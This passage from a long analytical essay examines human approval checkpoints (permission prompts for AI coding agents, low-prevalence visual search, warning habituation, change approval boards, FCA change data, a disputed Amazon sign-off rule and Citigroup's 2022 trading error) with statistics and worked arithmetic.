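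Switching the whole session to manual mode also stops the classifier from reviewing the agent's actions. A user can instead stay in auto mode and write ask rules for the few commands that matter. Anthropic says these rules still force a prompt. The classifier continues to handle routine commands, so a prompt about a deployment or a database change stands out to the user.

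## Experiments on rare targets, repeated warnings and interruptions

Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The rarity of those commands may be part of the reason. For two decades psychologists have asked volunteers to look for weapons, tools or letters in cluttered pictures, and volunteers miss a much larger share of these targets when they seldom appear.

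In the best-known of these experiments, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for targets in images somewhat like airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect ("prevalence" means the base rate).

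### A stricter threshold or a shorter search

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got a similar result when volunteers looked for tools among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Their figures can be used to separate two explanations. Signal detection theory assumes that each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a target, and that the viewer answers "present" when the evidence passes a threshold. People may miss more targets because they get worse at telling targets from other objects (lower sensitivity, written d′) or because they demand more evidence (a higher threshold, written c). Both numbers follow from the hit rate, which is the catch rate under another name, and the false alarm rate, which corresponds to the false block rate:

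d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The last two columns below show the results of applying these formulas to the averages of ten volunteers.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
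| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

As targets become rarer, viewers' sensitivity stays the same, but their threshold for reporting a target, c, rises. To make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, a viewer should raise c by about 1.0 when the base rate falls from 50% to 2%. The volunteers raised it by 0.8, so the change isn't simply carelessness. But a missed bomb is much worse than a needless bag search, so a threshold that suits the base rate may still be too high.

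A higher c, however, could mean either that viewers judged each object more strictly or that they stopped looking sooner, since both lead them to find fewer targets and mistake fewer harmless objects for targets. Eye tracking can distinguish these explanations. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 undergraduates who searched arrays of 24 letters for a T or an O, each present 10% of the time. The students missed 32% of the targets. In about 18% of the arrays that contained a target, they never looked at it, and in about 14% they looked at it and still answered that it was absent. On average, they looked at 16 or 17 of the 24 letters before giving up. Both failures occurred, but the experiment had no session with common targets, so it can't show which one increases more as targets become rare.

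Some misses happen only because people press the wrong key. Half of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers had a key that reversed their previous answer. When 2% of the images contained a tool, this group missed 27% of the tools at first, but only 10% after corrections. In the corrected cases, they had noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later used simulated baggage images, which are harder to search, and found that people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even with a correction key. Giving users a few seconds to cancel an approved command would probably catch some slips, but not dangers they never noticed.

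Fleck and Mitroff tested 20 young adults for about 80 minutes, and each answer took less than three seconds on average. Much of this literature uses the same design, so it matters whether the result holds across many experiments.

### How general the effect is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The threshold for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large difference for psychology. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The shift in threshold was not reliably smaller for professional screeners and radiologists than for novices. The true average shift is probably below 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data.

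The threshold shifted by about one standard deviation more when people were told after every image whether they were right than when they got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of "correct, no target" teaches people how rare targets are. Airport screeners and doctors seldom get such prompt feedback, so experiments that provide it may exaggerate the problem in those jobs.

Judging a single command may also be less like searching a suitcase than like sorting items one by one into categories. When people sort without feedback, rarity can lower their threshold, so that they begin to count milder cases as clear ones disappear. With feedback, the usual tendency to miss rare cases returns. A programmer who approves a command and sees it run without trouble gets a kind of feedback, nearly always favorable, so I expect that tendency at permission prompts too.

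 That remains an inference from pictures of cells, faces and roads, since none of these experiments used permission prompts.

Most of the pooled experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of images, far more than one in 10,000. Data from an airport-screening game cover rarer targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the gap.

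### Attempts at a cure

Most remedies for missed rare targets have failed. Becker and colleagues list several: showing people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at, splitting the picture into two halves shown in turn, and making people wait before they could answer. Filming the volunteers improved their detection overall but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports better results with unequal rewards for different targets, which helped people find the rare ones, though prevalence still influenced the search more than reward did.

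The effect disappeared when experimenters asked people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. People then often picked the real target, but they also had to pick something in every harmless picture. The effect returned when other researchers added a second question asking whether the chosen item really was a target.

Temporarily making targets common works better. Of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only one raised detection. They interrupted a long run of rare targets with short bursts of frequent ones and gave feedback during the bursts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the bursts also raised false alarms.

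Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates searched 250 ordinary arrays, a tenth of which contained a target. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback improved detection of the ordinary targets about as much as a burst did, with no detectable rise in false alarms. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked sooner at letters that resembled the target planted most often, but they did not look at more letters overall.

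When every planted target was a T, students got no better at finding an O. Planting one kind of dangerous command may therefore train reviewers to spot only that kind. Another limitation is that the rate of planted arrays was high, at one in six.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have used planted tests for years, at a much lower rate. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If not, staff examine the bag further. In the European Union, screeners who catch too few projected threats must take extra training.

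Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years to find how many a screener must see before their score reflects skill rather than luck. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups, took 125 projected threats per screener on average. Reaching 0.9, preferable when a bad score has consequences, took 481. The average screener saw 345 in half a year.

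At this airport, 2.9% of bags had a projected threat. If programmers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, a programmer who answers 200 prompts a day, with commands planted at the same rate, would need about 22 working days to reach 125 planted commands and 83 days to reach 481. A company can therefore use planted tests to measure its overall catch rate fairly quickly, but ranking individual reviewers takes months.

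The scores reflect the ability to find real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, the airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, probably because some projections look artificial and are easy to spot. This should be less of a problem with planted commands, because a line of text shows no visible sign of having been inserted.

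It is harder to say whether projection keeps screeners attentive. Average scores rose over the four years, but the screeners may have been learning the stored images. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group working without projection, so their data support it as a measuring tool more than as a remedy for inattention. They also warn that when the system reports that a suspicious bag contains no projected threat, a screener may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all.

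### Time at the screen and pace of work

European rules allow a screener to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch. The limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In these studies people often begin to miss signals after 15 to 20 minutes.

Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested the limit on 71 professional screeners, who inspected images in a laboratory for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and some without. Neither group became less able to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, although those without breaks reported more distress. When one image in eight contained a threat, which is still far more than at any airport, screeners became more reluctant to report one after the first 20 minutes, and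 this reluctance then stayed steady.

Buser then let screeners at an airport work for up to an hour on real baggage. Their hit rate on projected threats fell with time only when they were inspecting many images per minute. An earlier study of sessions of up to 30 minutes had found the same pattern, with a drop of about two percentage points at more than 5.4 images a minute. Buser's screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and stopped after 35 minutes on average, so the longest sessions may be those in which they felt freshest. Even so, the results suggest limiting how fast requests reach a reviewer as well as how many hours the reviewer works. They also make it seem less likely that the steep fall among Anthropic's testers was an unavoidable effect of time.

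### Repeated warnings

People overlook security warnings because they have seen them before, even though a warning fills the screen and is easier to see than a weapon in an X-ray image. This weakening of a response as the same stimulus repeats is called habituation.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling, but it fell less for warnings whose appearance kept changing. A weaker brain response doesn't prove a worse decision, since people need less effort to recognize any familiar picture. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence about decisions. It included a three-week experiment with permission warnings on people's own phones. Users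 heeded the warnings less over time, and the decline was slower when the warnings varied in appearance.

*Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) examined the list of permissions that Android then showed users just before they installed an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, both in a survey of 308 users and in a laboratory study of 25. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, so many people who did read the list would not have understood what they were allowing.

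Browser data show that people heed some kinds of warning. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings shown to ordinary users of Firefox and Chrome. Users overrode about a tenth of the warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) in Firefox and about a quarter in Chrome.

Users more often overrode warnings about a site's security certificate, which is supposed to prove the site's identity. They clicked through a third of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the two browsers designed the warning differently and Firefox could remember an exception and not show the warning again. Certificate warnings often appear on honest sites whose owners have made a technical mistake, so a user who has seen several of those has good reason to click through the next one.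 Malware warnings are rarer and more often right. The `npm test` prompt is more like the certificate warning.

### Login approvals

To protect accounts, many companies ask the owner to approve a login on their phone after someone enters the password. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger that request repeatedly until the owner gives in.

Microsoft reported in *Defend Your Users from MFA Fatigue Attacks* (2022) that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. That is a catch rate of about 99%, far higher than any in the coding study. But if an attacker has the passwords of 100 employees and sends each of them one request, there is still a 63% chance that at least one accepts, assuming the employees decide independently. Repeated requests to the same person add to the risk.

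Microsoft's remedy was number matching, which it made compulsory for these phone requests in 2023. The login screen displays a number, which the owner has to type into the phone. An owner who isn't logging in doesn't see the number, so a reflexive tap no longer lets the attacker in. The attacker now has to pass the number to the victim, for instance by posing as technical support on the phone. The extra step works because it requires information that only the person who started the login should have. Making a programmer type a random number before a command runs would slow the programmer down without requiring any such information. Typing the name of the database that the command will delete comes closer, because the programmer has to notice which database it is.

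### A second person

If two people each miss 30% of dangerous items and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. In practice their misses are rarely independent, because dangerous items are equally rare for both and each person may rely on the other to look carefully.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had students fly a simple flight simulator, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that monitored the instruments. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem the aid failed to report, and as likely to follow an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the aid had not reported.

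The evidence is mixed on whether a second searcher helps find rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen. A company that pays for a second reviewer should therefore plant tests for the pair as well as for each member, because multiplying their separate miss rates will understate how often both miss the same target.

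### What an interruption costs

The cost example at the start assumed that each prompt takes the reviewer a minute of getting back into other work. Experiments only partly support this. For *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 university students answer e-mails in a simulated office job. Students interrupted with questions finished the e-mails sooner than the others, not counting the time spent on the interruptions, and the quality was no worse. They worked faster to make up for the interruptions, and reported more stress, frustration and time pressure.

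Interruptions can cause errors when the work has to follow a fixed order. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick had students repeat a sequence of short steps from memory. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which they resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled it. The students made no more mistakes than usual within a step. A three-second approval can thus cause an error in the task it interrupts.

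Both experiments used tasks that students could learn within a single session. A programmer halfway through tracing a fault has much more to remember and probably loses more when a prompt appears. An estimate of one minute per prompt may be too high for answering e-mail and too low for debugging, and it leaves out the harm from any mistakes.

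## Change approval in software deployment

Even when an agent works overnight without permission prompts, someone usually has to approve its pull requests before the code reaches customers. Companies required such approvals long before agents existed. These approvals are easier to evaluate than permission prompts because harmful changes are common enough to count. At British financial firms, 1.6% of changes to live systems caused an incident in 2019, which is 160 times the rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier for an agent's commands.

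### From code to production

Suppose a programmer at a bank changes how its app calculates interest. The programmer saves the change in version control and opens a pull request. Automated tests run within minutes, and many teams block anyone from merging a change that fails them. A colleague then reads the altered lines and either approves the change or asks for corrections. This peer review is the approval checkpoint closest to the code. Once the colleague approves, the change joins the main version of the program.

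At many large companies, the change then waits again for approval from a change advisory board, a committee that approves releases to production. Firms with strict procedures may also require approval from several levels of management, allow releases only at set times, and forbid the person who requested a change from carrying it out, according to Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a survey of more than 2,400 technology workers.

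Engineers can still limit the damage from a bad change after it has passed every checkpoint. In a canary deployment, they give the new version to a small share of users first and watch for errors. With a feature flag, they can switch the new code off without another release. Both matter most when a faulty deployment does harm within minutes, as one did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

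A peer reviewer reads the code, while a board mostly works from a written description of the change, its risks and its timing. Board members may know that another team plans to replace the database the same evening, but they can't easily spot a wrong formula in the code.

Regulators often require that someone other than the author approve each change, a rule known as segregation of duties. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a report from Google's DORA research program, argues that peer review can satisfy this rule without an approval board, as long as the system records who approved what. It also suggests automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

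### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence against boards comes from *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), which used surveys from 2014 to 2017 with more than 23,000 responses from people at over 2,000 organizations. Respondents reported how often they released software, how long finished code took to reach production, how long they took to restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed.

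Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released less often, waited longer and recovered more slowly, but the share of their changes that failed was no lower. *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021) quotes the book's judgment that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Warne (2019) notes in *Book review* that teams with only peer review, or with no approval process, performed better. The blogger mattorb quotes a passage saying that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with performance.

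DORA asked about approvals again in 2019, in a survey of almost 1,000 people. Respondents whose organizations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers". DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The report probably misstates earlier research when it describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures, because the report's next paragraph cites the same research for the opposite conclusion.

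The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against formal approval than it may seem. Low performers were the slowest and least stable of four groups, and made up 12% of respondents. If 2.6 is a ratio of probabilities, at most 31% of respondents with formal approval were low performers, however common such approval was. Part of the slowness also comes from the measure itself, because DORA counts the time from finished code to production, including any days spent waiting for a board's approval.

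### How far to trust the surveys

The evidence that change approval boards slow delivery is fairly convincing, since a committee that meets once a week will almost inevitably delay changes. The evidence that boards don't prevent failures is much weaker, because a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the boards or the failures came first. DORA itself observes that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong. Suppose that without boards, 10% of changes would fail at unreliable firms and 5% at reliable ones. If only the unreliable firms set up boards, and the boards cut failures by half, a survey would find a 5% failure rate at both kinds of firm, and boards would appear to have no effect.

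Organization size may also matter. DORA found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones, and attributed this partly to heavy approval processes and partly to systems whose parts depend closely on one another. A small company with simple software may need no approval board and also have few failures, but the lack of a board would not be the reason it has few failures.

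The survey also measured failure rates coarsely. Respondents in 2019 chose from a list of ranges, the lowest of which was 0% to 15%, so a board that cut failures from 4% to 2% would not have changed the answer. Since the average at British financial firms was 1.6%, the survey could have missed most of a board's possible benefit at a well-run bank.

DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It gives a margin of error of 3%, but that calculation assumes a random sample. In a foreword to *Accelerate*, the software developer Martin Fowler praises the analysis but warns that the surveys record perceptions and may not represent the industry. He wanted other teams to confirm the results by other methods. *A review of Accelerate*, by a working software engineer, calls the book's claim of scientific validation questionable but finds most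 of the advice sound.

Puppet and CircleCI's survey appears to confirm this. The share of firms with a highly inefficient approval process was 9% where formal approval was light, 58% where it was moderate and 83% where it was heavy. However, the survey measured efficiency partly by whether a process needed only one approval, and formality partly by whether it needed approval from several levels of management, so some of the correlation is true by definition.

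### Why delay might cause failures

DORA suggests how approval boards could make failures more common. If approval takes a week, programmers save up their changes and release them together. A large release is more likely to contain a fault and has a bigger effect on the live system. After an outage, managers add more approvals, which makes the next release even larger. DORA tested the link between approvals, larger and less frequent releases, and failures, and reports that the data supported it.

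The arithmetic behind the first step is simple. If each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and faults are independent, the chance that a release of n changes contains at least one is:

chance of a faulty release = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each change independently has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that a release contains at least one fault is 1% for a single change, 18% for 20 changes and 39% for 50. Yet 50 changes contain half a fault on average whether a team releases them together or one at a time. A survey that measures the share of releases that fail will therefore show larger batches doing worse even if batching does no harm.

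Large batches may do extra harm because their faults are harder to trace and undo. When a release of 50 changes breaks the site, engineers must work out which change is to blame, and if they withdraw the release they also lose 49 good ones. When a release contains a single change, they know where to look, and the programmer still remembers writing it. Finding faults early also makes it less likely that later work will be built on them. These are good reasons to expect shorter outages from small releases, but the case for fewer faults is weaker.

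The same arithmetic complicates the finding that boards make no difference to failure rates. Suppose two teams each see 10% of their releases fail, but one releases changes one at a time and the other, which has a board, releases them 20 at a time. The first team has a fault in 10% of its changes and the second in about 0.5%. It would be wrong to credit the board with a gap that large, but failure rates mean little unless we know how many changes each release contains.

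### A million changes at British financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, had better data. In February 2021 it published a review of more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019, based on the firms' own records. Failed changes accounted for about a quarter of all high-severity incidents, according to the FCA's summary. Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* gives the main figures, and the other numbers in this table follow from them.

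| Type of change | Changes (implied) | Caused an incident | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 68,000 | 3.8% | 2,600 |
| All others | 792,000 | 1.4% | 11,200 |
| Total | 860,000 | 1.6% | 13,767 |

The implied total is less than a million, so the incident rate may cover only part of the sample. About 14% of the incidents, or around 80 per firm, affected customers.

Major changes failed more often, but they were few, and 81% of the incidents came from other changes. A board that reviewed only major changes could therefore have prevented at most 19% of incidents. Incidents from major changes may have done more damage than the rest, but the published percentages don't show how the damage was divided.

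Emergency changes caused an incident in 1.5% of cases, slightly less than average, although firms often rush them through with less review. Review may still prevent incidents, because the low rate has other possible explanations. The FCA suggests that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), it also suggests that an incident may already be open when the change goes in. Staff might then record a failed fix as part of the old incident, which would make the 1.5% figure too low.

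Most firms changed their core systems only between once a month and once a quarter, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2021). The records also give some support to small releases, since firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. But those firms also relied more on automation, and 78% of the firms that released at least weekly had a mostly or fully automated process. The review can't separate the effect of small releases from that of better tools.

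### Were the boards rubber-stamping?

The FCA found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board had rejected none all year. It said this "raises questions" about boards as a safeguard. The law firm Osborne Clarke goes further, describing a tendency toward rubber-stamping. Johnston, who writes for a company that sells compliance software, calls the boards "risk theatre".

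A 90% approval rate does not show that. If 3.8% of major changes are harmful, a perfect board would approve 96.2% of them. A board that approves 90% refuses 10%, more than twice as many as it would need to refuse if it could identify the harmful ones.

The 3.8% is also the failure rate of changes that went ahead, so it leaves out whatever the boards had stopped. Take 1,000 major changes, of which a board approves exactly 900. At 3.8%, about 34 of those cause incidents. What the board achieved depends on the 100 that it refused:

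| Harmful changes among the 100 refused | Base rate before review | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (refused at random) | 3.8% | 10% |
| 50 | 8.4% | 59% |
| 100 | 13.4% | 75% |

The FCA's figures are consistent with both a board that decides at random and one that stops three-quarters of harmful changes. Interpreting them this way also requires assuming that major changes failed at the same rate with or without board review, since only some firms used boards. To measure how well its board screens changes, a firm would have to follow up the refused changes or plant faulty proposals among the real ones.

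The boards that refused nothing are harder to defend. If 3.8% of major changes are harmful, a board that reviewed only 20 in a year had a 46% chance of never seeing a harmful one, and a board that reviewed 100 had a 2% chance. At that higher volume, a board with no refusals almost certainly let something harmful through. It could still have been useful if programmers prepared more carefully because they expected questions, or withdrew weak proposals before the meeting. Simmons & Simmons report that the FCA suggests boards may act more like "flight control", keeping changes from colliding. Such a board improves safety by rescheduling changes, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

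Surveys of the people involved are a poor guide to how well change approval works. Most firms told the FCA that they were confident in how they assessed and approved major changes, but Osborne Clarke suspects they were overconfident. Puppet and CircleCI similarly found that the firms with the most formal approval had the greatest faith in their process, even though their staff reported that approvers often rubber-stamped changes and that teams bypassed the process without consequences. Another group of firms with heavy approval and little automation mostly followed the rules but had little faith in them.

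The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of incidents from changes. Governance here means all the rules and responsibilities for changes, including any board. The finding is some evidence against the view that formal control is useless, though it has the same weakness as the surveys, since a firm that suffers a bad outage is likely to replace its rules with new ones. Similarly, DORA's 2019 survey found that respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to belong to the best-performing group. Both results may simply mean that people do better with a process they know.

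### What a board and a peer reviewer cost

The cost formula given at the start can be applied to a board using assumed numbers. If eight people meet for an hour, each at $100, and decide on 20 changes, the meeting costs $40 per change. At a 90% approval rate, that is $400 per refusal. If every refused change was harmful, the firm paid $400 for each incident it avoided. If the board refused changes at random, only one refused change in 26 was harmful, so the firm paid about $10,500 per avoided incident and refused 25 good changes for each harmful one.

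Even the higher figure is about half the cost per catch of reviewing time alone at permission prompts, because harmful changes are much more common than harmful commands. The delay probably costs more than the meeting. If the board meets weekly, a change finished at a random moment waits three and a half days on average. If each day of delay costs the firm $100 in lost benefits, waiting adds $350 per change, whether the change is good or bad, which is nearly nine times the cost of the meeting.

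Peer review is much faster. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) examined nine million reviewed changes at Google for *Modern Code Review* and found that the median change completed the whole review process in under four hours. Small changes typically got a first response within an hour, and very large ones in about five hours. Changes were small, with a median of 24 altered lines. Earlier measurements at three Microsoft product groups gave median approval times of roughly 15 to 20 hours.

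Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing code, which at $100 an hour comes to about $16,000 a year for each developer. It is much less clear how many failures these reviews prevent. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain.

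The 15% figure is the share of review comments that concern defects, not the share of defects that reviewers find. A reviewer who leaves 20 comments, three of them about defects, may have found every defect in the change or a tenth of them. The figure does show that companies get other benefits from peer review, such as code that the next programmer can understand. Judging review only by the incidents it prevents would therefore undervalue it, though it may prevent fewer incidents than a firm expects.

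### More code for the same reviewers

AI agents have changed the balance between writing code and checking it. *AI in engineering*, by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, reports that AI wrote more than half of all merged code in the second quarter of 2026. If removing permission prompts lets programmers produce more pull requests, as Anthropic's figures suggest, the extra ones go to human reviewers.

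Waiting times rise sharply with such an increase. If a team's reviewers need 20 minutes per pull request and are busy for 60% of the time they set aside for reviewing, a pull request waits 30 minutes on average in the simple queueing model introduced at the start. If agents raise the number of pull requests by half, the reviewers are busy 90% of the time and the average wait is three hours. If the increase is two-thirds instead, the queue never clears unless people review faster or less carefully.

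LinearB, which sells software for managing programming teams, found in its 2026 benchmarks that teams merge AI-assisted pull requests at less than half the rate of human-written ones. It describes review as a major bottleneck. If people read all of these pull requests, each merged AI-assisted change takes more than twice as many reviews as a human-written one. Like any approval rate, the low merge rate is ambiguous. Reviewers could be catching bad code, programmers could be trying several versions and dropping most of them because each attempt takes little effort, or many requests could be stuck in the queue.

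DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in 2025. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarizes the result as higher throughput from AI, "but often at the cost of stability". DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, call AI an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of well-run organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. This survey has the same limits as its predecessors, but the trade-off is still striking because DORA had for years reported speed and stability rising together.

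Larger changes are one plausible reason. An agent can write 1,000 lines almost as easily as 50, so a team can end up with the large batches that DORA warned about even when no approval board is slowing it down. DX reports growing concern about pull request size, programmers' confidence in their changes and failure rates. The number of changes matters too. As Puppet and CircleCI pointed out in 2020, a firm that makes 500 changes a week and sees 1% of them fail averages one incident every working day. If agents double the number of changes, the firm will average two a day even if the code is as good as before.

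DORA's 2026 report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development*, examines when time saved in writing code produces a return for the business. Kodus' *DORA 2026* concludes from it that faster pull requests bring little if the rest of the process can't keep up, and that the return depends on code review. Kodus has a commercial reason to emphasize review because it sells a code review tool, but the queueing arithmetic leads to the same conclusion.

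Adding an approval board would be a poor response, because its members would review the same code later and know less about it. DORA recommends that teams use automated checks to flag high-risk changes early and give those extra scrutiny. Reviewers would then see a higher share of changes that cause incidents, much as a filter raises the share of harmful commands in an agent's requests for approval. In the FCA's data, 3.8% of changes labelled "major" led to incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes, and most incidents came from changes without that label. Firms would therefore need a better predictor of incidents than the "major" label.

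### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the press reported that Amazon had introduced just such an extra checkpoint for AI-assisted code. Amazon says that it did not.

The dispute began with an earlier outage in mid-December 2025, when a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was disrupted for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon denied that AI was to blame and said the disruption was limited to one service, which customers use to track their spending. But it also said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon did not explain who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by agents.

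In early March, some customers of Amazon's shopping site could not see prices or check out. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), the *Financial Times* then reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had called engineers to a meeting about recent outages, and that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. A briefing document listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that the damage spread widely.

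Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It says that the meeting was a routine weekly review, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

According to Fortune (2026), the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the briefing document, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion suggests that at least one person at Amazon considered AI a wider problem than the company admits. Given Amazon's flat denial, however, the case is not evidence that the company adopted a sign-off rule or that such a rule works. Treadwell may have proposed one that Amazon then dropped, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the plan. The peer review requirement at AWS is separate, and Amazon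 announced it itself.

A rule like the one reported would have had trouble catching the incident that Amazon describes. The engineer acted on outdated advice, and if AI wrote none of the code, the change might not have been marked as AI-assisted. A senior colleague might have noticed that the advice was outdated, but only if the change had been sent to one for review. Where AI writes half of the code, the rule would also send a large share of junior and mid-level engineers' work to a small group of senior engineers, whose queue would grow as described above.

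Amazon says its systems allowed one team's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. This suggests a different remedy, such as a canary deployment or an automatic limit on how far a change can spread. Either would contain such a mistake, whether it came from a person or an AI tool, without depending on a reviewer to notice it.

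## Citigroup's trading and payment errors

Banks and trading firms have long used automatic limits to contain mistakes, along with warnings, second approvers and monitoring staff. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of European shares entered an order for $444 billion, which tested most of these controls.

### From $58 million to $444 billion

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares that tracked a European index. The order screen had separate boxes for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 orders, one per stock, worth $444 billion.

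Several fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader checked only the one that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could either cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The basket was more than 4,000 times over the soft limit on its total value, but the warning about this was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price data.

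A second pop-up asked for final confirmation and showed the value of the orders that the hard blocks had let through, about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK. Orders began entering Citigroup's trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on both pop-ups. To read every warning, the trader would have had to go through 40 screens.

The algorithm began selling in small slices, scheduled to last all day. At 09:07 the trader opened a different program to check a junior colleague's entry. The program showed that the desk had a large and growing bet against European shares, when the trader expected the opposite. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

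The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's fine also covered four years of weak trading controls.

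### What each control stopped

The FCA traced the order through Citigroup's systems, which makes it possible to compare hard and soft stops on the same mistake.

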